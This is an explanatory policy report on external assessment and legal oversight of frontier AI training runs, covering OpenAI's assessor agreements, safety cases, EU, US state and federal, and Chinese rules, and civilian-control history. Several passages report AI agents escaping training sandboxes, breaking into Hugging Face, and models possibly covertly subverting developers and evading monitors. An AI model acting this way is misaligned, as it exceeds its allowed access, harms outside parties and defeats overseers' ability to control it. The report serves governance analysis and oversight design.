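OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with four organisations. Mowshowitz went through the terms one by one, and the table summarises them.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data; two public reports |
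| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope; a broader study of monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Embedded researchers; findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some publication |

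Apollo's assignment is close to an audit of a safety case. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims support one another. If monitors could not detect that reasoning, for example, a lack of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence that models had made none.

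The publication terms are the most detailed part. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its report and disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers could learn that information is missing without learning what it is.

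Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The agreements are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

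The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed made similar criticisms. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and further embedded work is supposed to follow. It told ITPro and others in its announcement that assessors would have "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and could look for failures the company had not anticipated. The company also says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that in October,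 while defending the dismissals, OpenAI had repeated that it was "committed to embedding external assessors".

Both accounts can be accurate. Six people with access to unreleased checkpoints for four months can learn far more than a team that tests a finished model, and as far as is known, no law required OpenAI to admit them. But OpenAI defines their access project by project, so they are less free than an employee to follow up something they overhear. The published terms also give none of the assessors the power to stop a run. If METR finds serious misbehaviour in the largest RL run, it can tell OpenAI and perhaps later the public, but OpenAI decides what to do.

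### The White House Accord, a standards body and verification bodies

OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI cited the accord in November but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and he takes the omission as a sign of retreat.

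An auditor also needs a standard to check against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could, for example, define what a safety case for an RL run must contain, so that "approved" means the same thing at each company. If the founders also fund and govern the body, they will be setting the standards auditors use to judge them. Smaller developers may suspect that the rules favor companies that can afford a large safety department.

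In an essay of 30 November, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a shared rule limiting how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each successive threshold, and the first check would concern monitorability. Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, would be one way to measure progress towards a threshold. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass, and no auditor could certify compliance until both are settled.

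California has considered giving private assessors a legal role. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Because certification would be worth money to developers, they would have a reason to cooperate with certifiers but also to look for the most lenient one. The state would therefore have to check the certifiers' work.

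### A named person, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026, before OpenAI's agreements. They found that outsiders at most laboratories could ask, warn or publish, but could not stop anything. They want every company that builds, funds or uses frontier AI to say who inside it can say no, who outside it can check, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They say a proper answer must include a person's name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that the company has used or has tested under independent observation. A company that has done neither should say so.

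The first measure is a record of every consequential decision, written before anyone acts on the decision. It identifies who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. Someone later adds the outcome. The supervisor reads the whole record, and the public sees a summary that names managers who override warnings but not junior engineers who object.

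The record has to cover the earlier decisions that make a release inevitable, such as which training environments the company filtered and which incidents it classed as minor. After a serious failure, a public review would examine whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Judging by outcomes alone encourages people to avoid difficult cases, as when surgeons refuse to operate on the sickest patients to protect their mortality figures.

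OpenAI's safety-case guidelines meet part of this standard. They identify reviewers by role, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a person who can answer questions afterwards. The company has used a stop, and its 30-minute rule is measurable. But it has not published how many decisions changed after someone objected, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number. A company might never stop a run because its staff revise bad plans early, or because nobody dares to object. A count of changed decisions would help distinguish these cases.

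The second measure is an outside supervisor with the power to stop an activity. A company could grant this power by contract before any law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks and later became binding.

The third measure is to publish two "clocks", the time a company takes to build a system and the time it takes to check one. Suppose a company produces a new version of a model every 30 days and its evaluators need 40 days to check each one. After 360 days it has built 12 versions and checked 9, so three are waiting. If agents then halve the building time and checking time stays the same, the company builds 24 versions in the next 360 days and the backlog grows to 18. The company then has to build less often, check faster or use models that nobody has finished checking.

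A company can make the second clock look better by checking less, so it would have to publish what the checks include and keep that list stable enough for readers to compare years. Even so, publishing the clocks would reveal little about a company's technology, and a single company could do it next week. The proposal starts with publication alone and adds contracts and law later. Publication alone would have shown people outside OpenAI who approved the August restart, but it would not have let them delay it.

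### Capture, liability and cost

An outside assessor can come to share the interests of the company it assesses, which economists call capture. OpenAI chose its four assessors, agreed the scope with each and can decide whether to invite them back. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as evidence of good motives, but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from the earlier pilot. An assessor that hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften its conclusions, but none of this shows that any assessor has done so.

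Companies could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund that assigns their assessors. Fixed terms would also help, by preventing a company from ending an assessment because it dislikes the first results. A right to publish is probably the most useful protection for now, because even assessors with no power over the training run could embarrass a company by reporting that it refused them evidence.

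Giving an assessor the power to stop a training run would raise the question of who pays for mistakes. If stopping a large run costs $20 million a day, as in an earlier example, a ten-day stop over a false alarm would cost the company $200 million. A small nonprofit couldn't pay that, and would never use the power if it might have to. The contract would have to protect the assessor from liability for stops made in good faith. It should not excuse an assessor who approves a run without reading the evidence, because then neither side would lose anything by a careless approval.

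A dissent report that predicts an accident would be valuable evidence for anyone who sues the company after one, so lawyers may advise staff to write mild dissents or raise their doubts in person. The kind of review that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would partly address this problem, because a record of a warning and a reasoned reply would help the company defend a sensible decision. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the record that way.

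Outside assessors cost little compared with delay. Apollo's team of six will work for four months, which comes to $1.2 million at an assumed $50,000 per person-month. Stopping the run in the example for two hours would cost more than that. This is a good reason to let assessors follow a run from the start instead of pausing it while they form an opinion.

### The evidence so far

No known study compares AI companies that use safety cases with companies that don't. The record from other industries is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can yet calculate a new model's behavior as a nuclear engineer can calculate a pipe's behavior under pressure. Mowshowitz doubts that even full compliance with OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries particularly about methods that list risks one by one, since the list may omit the real danger.

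The incidents of 2026 suggest that a safety case might help more by setting a rule about when to stop than by confidently predicting that nothing will go wrong. Before July, a safety case for OpenAI's hacking evaluations would probably have claimed that the agents were isolated, because the engineers believed it, and reviewers might well have accepted that. But if the case had lapsed whenever unauthorised traffic went unexplained, staff would have had to stop and investigate in May, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A safety case might easily have missed the configuration flaw behind the September escape as well, and a rule about when to stop would likely have been more useful there too.

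David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, argues in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* that regulations alone won't be enough while companies hurry from one launch to the next. He calls for layered precautions like those at nuclear plants and airports. The Nimrod's history supports his argument, since the people behind its failed safety case were sure of the answer before they began.

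Companies could find out fairly quickly whether their safety cases are any good, because each case contains predictions, such as how often agents will try to escape and what share of attempts the monitors will catch. When a run ends, an assessor could compare the predictions with the transcripts and publish the difference. In the example above, a team that predicted 10 escape attempts and saw 400 would have to explain why its next safety case should be trusted.

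## What laws require before and during training

OpenAI voluntarily introduced safety cases for its training runs. No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get a safety case accepted before a run begins. Several laws apply before a model's release, but most of them require the developer to produce a policy or a report and let it continue training.

### Four duties

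A legislature can require a developer to have a policy, notify an authority, submit evidence or obtain consent. Suppose a company plans to start a large run on 1 March. If it only needs a policy, it can rely on a document already on its website that explains how it assesses dangerous abilities, and it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the run. If it must notify an authority, an official learns the run's size and perhaps its dates. If it must submit evidence, the official also gets something to check, such as test results or a security plan. If it must obtain consent, it has to wait for an answer before starting, which the other three requirements don't demand.

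The table covers the main laws, including two that no longer matter in practice but went further than their successors.

| Law | Policy | Notice of a run | Evidence | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Safety framework | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Model report around release; more on request | No |
| SB 53, California | Published framework | No | Summaries on internal use; public report at release | No |
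| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Published framework | No, but the company registers | Much as in California | No |
| China's science-ethics review | Ethics committee | Registration of listed projects | Project application | Yes, for some projects |
| Executive Order 14110, US (revoked 2025) | No | Yes, including planned runs | Security measures; test results | No |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Yes, before training | No | Audits; compliance statements | No |

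### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52* as of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. So a developer that decides in January to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP must give notice within two weeks of that decision, even if training begins in March. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore ask developers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run.

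The notice has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which amounts to a compute figure. The developer need not describe the architecture, the data or its security. The developer may argue that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It publishes a list of the models in this class, subject to trade secret protection. These steps determine which duties apply to the model, and training can continue throughout.

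The rule is less clear for a model that the developer never puts on sale. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a model purely for its own use therefore has a good argument that it need not notify. The better reading is that a company planning to sell in Europe must still notify early. The rule covers a developer that learns a model "will" meet the condition, and those words would have almost no purpose if the duty began only at release, since a developer nearly always finishes training before it sells the model.

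The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must complete a safety framework within weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. They must also keep assessing risk while they develop the model, running lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as set amounts of training compute. If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with development. This is the closest European law comes to a duty to stop a training run, but the developer decides whether the risk is unacceptable.

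OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much freedom the Code leaves. It gives two examples of trigger points for lighter tests: the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Neither is a fixed point in a training run. Staff may well test checkpoints anyway, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to do so when, say, a quarter of the compute has been used. Every six months the company decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

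The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these articles mentions halting a training run. The Commission might argue that a halt is one way to reduce a risk, and the developer would invoke the exclusion for research and development. No court has yet ruled on the question.

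### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require a similar description for decisions to start a training run.

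SB 53 does cover models before release, through its rule on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office can't refuse permission for that use, and the law sets no standard for the assessment. If stopping a training run costs $20 million a day, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals the cost of a 72-minute delay. A fine that small would deter a large developer mainly through bad publicity.

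New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will also have to register with a new state office, identifying themselves and their owners but not what they plan to train.

The Illinois legislature followed in spring 2026 by passing SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, treats the three states' laws as closely related and describes their common ground as transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. That description includes no requirement to give notice of a training run or get consent for one.

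### China's ethics review

China comes closest to having a consent rule. Its trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require a project leader to apply to an ethics committee before research starts. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. The rules cover research on people and animals, and other work that may create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at stake. A large chatbot probably falls into the first group.

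For most projects, approval comes from a committee that the research institution itself usually appoints. The measures set no FLOP threshold, and a company might get one approval for a whole research programme and then start several training runs under it. The outside experts are the stronger check, but a panel that asks about public opinion and personal dignity may never ask whether a sandbox is secure or whether people will be able to read the model's reasoning.

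### Two American rules that would have applied earlier

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used an emergency-production law to obtain information from AI developers. Anyone developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government about ongoing and planned training, security measures, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months. Belfield quotes the department's explanation that it asked about security because the government would find it difficult to rely on a model without knowing that it could withstand attack.

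President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposal. In June 2026 he signed a different order, under which federal agencies carry out voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Officials can learn as much from a voluntary review as from a mandatory one, but only about the developers that take part and the models they submit.

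SB 1047 was California's first attempt at a frontier law. It would have covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to send the protocol to the state's attorney general, who could have sued but could not have approved or rejected a training run. OpenAI built its fast shutdown service, Control Room, in November 2026, after several escapes. A shutdown requirement like SB 1047's might have led it to do so sooner.

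Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a smaller, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but left out the duties that applied before training.

### Three bills in Congress

#### The FRONTIER Act

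The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal version of the state laws, overseen by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its main duties would apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to publish a framework, pay for a yearly audit and send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of risks from internal use about every three months. The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by a licensed private body.

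Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. Although this resembles a licence requirement, the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a complete one. The fine for having no statement is $10,000 a day, or $1 million over a 100-day training run. If the run costs $2 billion, that is 0.05% of its cost.

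The framework rules would require a developer to explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Like California's rules, they don't mention the decision whether to train it.

The bill would allow the government to stop training. According to Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. At $20 million a day, a 45-day halt would cost a developer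 $900 million, which helps explain why the drafters attached so many conditions to the power.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original version would bar states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors.

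#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a narrower proposal. The Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and it could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day. The maximum happens to equal the assumed daily cost of stopping a large run, so a company fined that amount would gain nothing by defying the order.

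The bill covers a system only if its training used over $100 million of computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before, so it doesn't cover a model still in training, which has earned nothing. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But that incident involved an unreleased model and began in a structured test, both of which the bill excludes. As of late November, the bill was in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

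#### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced this bill in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, weights and training details on request. This would give the department stronger evidence than any of the other American proposals would. The programme would also draw up containment protocols and contingency plans, as Pistillo and colleagues note. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, but this penalty would take effect only after training had finished. There is no public sign that a committee has voted on the bill.

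All three bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain, because a Republican president can still veto it.

### One run, day by day

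Suppose New York's law is in force and an American company trains a model for 100 days at a steady 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, for a total of 5 × 10²⁶. Training passes 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of day 2 and 10²⁶ at the end of day 20. The company already counts as a large developer, has signed the European code, and settled the plan 60 days before training began. Staff start using the model on day 110, and customers get it on day 160.

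| Authority | Before day 1 | Day 2 | Day 20 | Release | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The expected compute; the company's framework | Nothing new | Nothing new | Report on the model's risks | No express power; can restrict sales |
| California | The framework | Nothing | Nothing | Public report on the model | No; can seek fines |
| New York | The framework; who owns the company | Nothing | Nothing | Public report on the model | No; can seek fines |
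| Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act passes as introduced | The framework; who owns the company | Nothing | Nothing | Public report on the model | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

The company should notify the Commission at least 46 days before the run starts, because the two-week deadline runs from when it settles the plan. If the company wrongly counted the two weeks from when the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, its notice would be due on day 16, with 16% of the training done. No American authority would receive notice of the run. California's officials could infer from public information about the company's size that it was probably training a model.

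Crossing 10²⁶ FLOP on day 20 makes no practical difference to this company, because it already has to follow its framework. By then it has spent about $400 million of the run's $2 billion budget.

The rule on internal use might not help either. Staff start using the model on day 110, and customers start on day 160. If the company files a quarterly summary on day 105, the next one is due around day 195. California officials could therefore read about the model in the press before they receive a confidential summary of the risks of using it internally.

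Suppose also that on day 50 a checkpoint turns out to be much better at hacking than anyone forecast. A signatory of the European code would have to reassess the risk and decide whether to proceed. The developer would not have to tell California or New York unless the discovery counted as a reportable incident.

### Compute thresholds and forecasts

A FLOP total measures only the size of a training run. Two companies could send the Commission identical notices even if one trained a conventional model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other used the same amount on a design that hides most of its reasoning.

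Thresholds also go out of date. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 will take 8 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and fall outside every American law described here. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. This would protect small developers as computing gets cheaper, but leave the government unable to lower the threshold if dangerous abilities come to require less of it. The American definitions count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing one model's training into stages.

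A notice sent before a run depends on the developer's own forecast, which may be wrong or dishonest. Belfield suggests comparing several forecasts, since the dates, compute, data and expected ability of a run should fit together. If the company in the example uses 100,000 chips for 100 days, each must perform about 580 trillion operations a second, which is plausible for current hardware. If it had reported 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same chips and dates, each chip would be running at a tenth of that rate, and an official should ask why. To run this check, the Commission would have to ask for the dates and the number of chips as well as the compute figure.

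New companies can also finish a run before any duty applies. Once the FRONTIER Act had been in force for a year, a developer would have 90 days from first counting as large to publish its framework and file its disclosure statement. A new company that counted as large from day 1 could train until day 90 without doing either. If it counted as large only from day 20, when it passed 10²⁶ FLOP, its deadline would fall on day 110, ten days after the run ended. The bill's definition includes companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which supports counting from day 1.

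### Confidential filings and unreleased models

Most of the information that authorities receive before release stays confidential. California exempts the summaries on internal use from its public-records law. The FRONTIER Act would let only officials with a specific need see such reports. Companies have a fair reason to want this confidentiality because, as Belfield acknowledges, a rival that knew the dates and size of a training run could estimate its cost and rush out a competing model.

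A confidential notice still lets government testers reserve staff for the weeks when a model will be ready, and lets security agencies help protect the cluster from theft. But outside researchers can't object to a plan they haven't seen, so the quality of the review depends on whether the agency employs anyone able to judge the plan. Belfield's compromise is to publish limited information, such as whether the company considers its security adequate, and give the details only to the government.

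The largest gap concerns models that are never released. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies' model reports cover individual models at public release, not how much development work the company has handed to AI agents. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report only on a model it releases, so the public may never get one on a model that a company withholds over safety concerns, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If staff keep using the model, California should at least receive a summary of any assessment the company makes.

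### Enforcement so far

No public record shows a fine or an order to halt training under any of these laws. By early December 2026, the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and New York's law had not taken effect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most important action so far, but the state filed it after the incidents it concerns.

Legislators have asked companies to write their own rules, which makes those rules difficult to enforce. An attorney general can penalise a company that breaks a promise in its published framework, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify who approves further training. OpenAI could therefore continue a run without breaking a promise about who approves it.

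Reporting deadlines also begin too late for some of the incidents they should cover. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours after it has enough information to reasonably believe it has lost control of a model. For the Hugging Face break-in, the 72 hours would probably have started only in July 2026, when OpenAI's engineers understood the traffic they had seen in May. California's definition is narrower still, because it includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A rule that made developers report unexplained traffic after a few days would have given an authority something to investigate in May, but it would also have produced many false alarms.

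### Why legislators stop short of consent

Lawmakers give different reasons for not requiring consent. The EU wrote its Act as a product law whose stated purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of AI. Obernolte wants rules that keep pace "without undermining American innovation", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resists anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

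Agencies also have practical reasons to prefer being notified of a training run over having to approve it. An official who must approve a run has to understand it, and the people best able to do so mostly work for the developers. If she approves a run that goes wrong, the government shares the blame, and the company can cite her approval in its defence. She has to justify a refusal with forecasts, because the model doesn't exist yet. A notice requirement avoids all these problems, and so does an emergency power that she uses only once there is evidence of danger.

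Developers have mostly asked for transparency. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei urged Congress to make companies disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. This would require companies to have a policy and submit some evidence, with both duties tied to release. In autumn 2026, many AI leaders said governments could play a crucial role in supervising development, but AP found it unclear how much oversight they would accept. They usually object that requiring consent would cause delays and put trade secrets at risk.

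These objections apply much less to a requirement that developers only notify the government. Developers wouldn't have to wait for a reply before training, and a confidential filing would protect most of their secrets. The United States required this kind of notice in 2023 and 2024, but no federal law has required it since January 2025.

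## Civilian control and government approval of training runs

An official with the power to approve a training run would have to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a better model, and would rely on engineers to estimate that danger. Scholars of the armed forces have studied this division of labour, which they call civilian control, for decades. Under civilian control, publicly accountable authorities decide the purposes and limits of a powerful technology, and the experts who build or operate it advise on the means.

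### Ends, means and monitoring

A government needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, but an army that strong could also overthrow the government. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that elected leaders choose the aims of a war and officers decide how to fight it, and that officers stay out of politics in return for this independence. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a legislature might set the acceptable chance that an agent escapes during training and leave engineers to design the sandbox.

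Peter Feaver argued in *Armed Servants* (2003) that civilians can't rely on professional habits alone to control the military. They delegate work to officers they can't fully observe, so they have to decide how closely to monitor them and how severely to punish disobedience. Officers can disobey quietly, for example by exaggerating the cost of an option they dislike.

Suppose a manager at an AI company would gain 10 units by hiding a training run from the government and lose 100 if caught. She has a selfish reason to report the run only if the chance of detection is above 10%. If hiding it avoids a one-day delay that would cost $20 million, and the fine is $1 million, as in California's law, the fine won't deter her even if she is certain to be caught.

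Feaver also held that civilians have a "right to be wrong", meaning that officers should warn them about a bad policy and then carry it out. Civilian control therefore doesn't guarantee wise decisions, and people who support it to slow AI may find that the civilians want to move quickly.

The military is a weak comparison for AI developers because an army belongs to the state, which hires its officers and can dismiss them. AI developers are private companies that built their models with their own money, so no government delegated the work to them. A legislature would have to pass a law to gain the kind of authority over a training run that it already has over an army.

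### The hydrogen bomb

Huntington's bargain works only if someone can separate ends from means, but a technical choice sometimes decides both. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the advisory committee.

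The advisers gave the effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but unanimously advised against it. The design had no built-in limit on its explosive power, so the weapon would be suited mainly to destroying cities. Choosing to build it would therefore also determine what kind of war the country prepared for. Six of the eight advisers present wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide".

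On Huntington's account, the advisers overstepped because they judged ends as well as means. But if they had reported only on feasibility, the president would have learned less about what he was choosing. The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb project. Truman met a committee of three senior officials on 31 January 1950, asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, and decided after about seven minutes to go ahead.

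Formally, this was civilian control, since an elected president heard expert advice and rejected it. However, the government had held nearly all of the debate in secret, and nobody yet knew how to make the weapon work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early 1951. Oppenheimer later testified that the new programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime research, urged the government to postpone the first full test so that the next president could decide whether to hold it. The test took place on 1 November, three days before the election.

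Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a working design, and once scientists had one, the government never seriously reconsidered whether the country wanted the weapon. An authority that approves a training run based on a forecast could make the same mistake. To avoid this, the law could require a second decision when the facts change, for example when a checkpoint is much more capable than the developer predicted.

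### Ownership, command and consultation

State ownership doesn't guarantee civilian control. The American government owned the laboratories that designed the hydrogen bomb, but it still had to decide who would set their goals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies. Someone outside the project would still need to set limits on it, because government engineers may be as eager to build the next model as engineers at a private company.

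A government can also command a company without settled rules. A minister's order to stop a training run may be fast and sensible. It becomes part of civilian control when a legislature has defined the powers behind it and a court or the legislature can correct it. The American president, for example, commands the armed forces, but Congress funds them and makes the rules that govern them.

Public consultation alone doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to decide whether a training run goes ahead. A company can hold meetings in ten cities, publish everything people said, and then start the run it had already planned.

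Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if somebody can stop a system. Institutional control also requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. OpenAI's Control Room gives the company a good deal of technical control over research jobs, but it gives public officials no institutional control because they can't order its use.

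### The argument for prior approval

Prior approval would give a public authority that kind of control before a run begins. The case for it has five premises:

1. Some training runs endanger people outside the company.
2. The danger can arise before release.
3. The developer doesn't bear the full cost of that danger.
4. A public authority could judge the evidence before the run starts.
5. Refusing permission would reduce the danger.

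The break-in at Hugging Face showed that model development can harm outsiders, but not that most large runs do. A law needs some way to identify the dangerous runs in advance. Belfield accepts that compute is only a proxy for risk, which governments use because they often learn what a model can do only after training. A compute threshold would therefore cover many harmless runs. He expects the burden to be modest because only five to ten companies can afford frontier runs and each carries out one or two a year, which would mean 5 to 20 applications annually.

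The same incident supports the premise that danger can arise before release, but also suggests that approval of pre-training might come at the wrong stage. During pre-training, a model mostly learns to predict text and has no tools for breaking into other systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run code. An authority worried about escapes should therefore concentrate on RL runs and tests that involve tools. Pre-training approval makes more sense for dangers that depend on early decisions, such as the theft of weights from a badly protected cluster or an architecture that makes later supervision harder.

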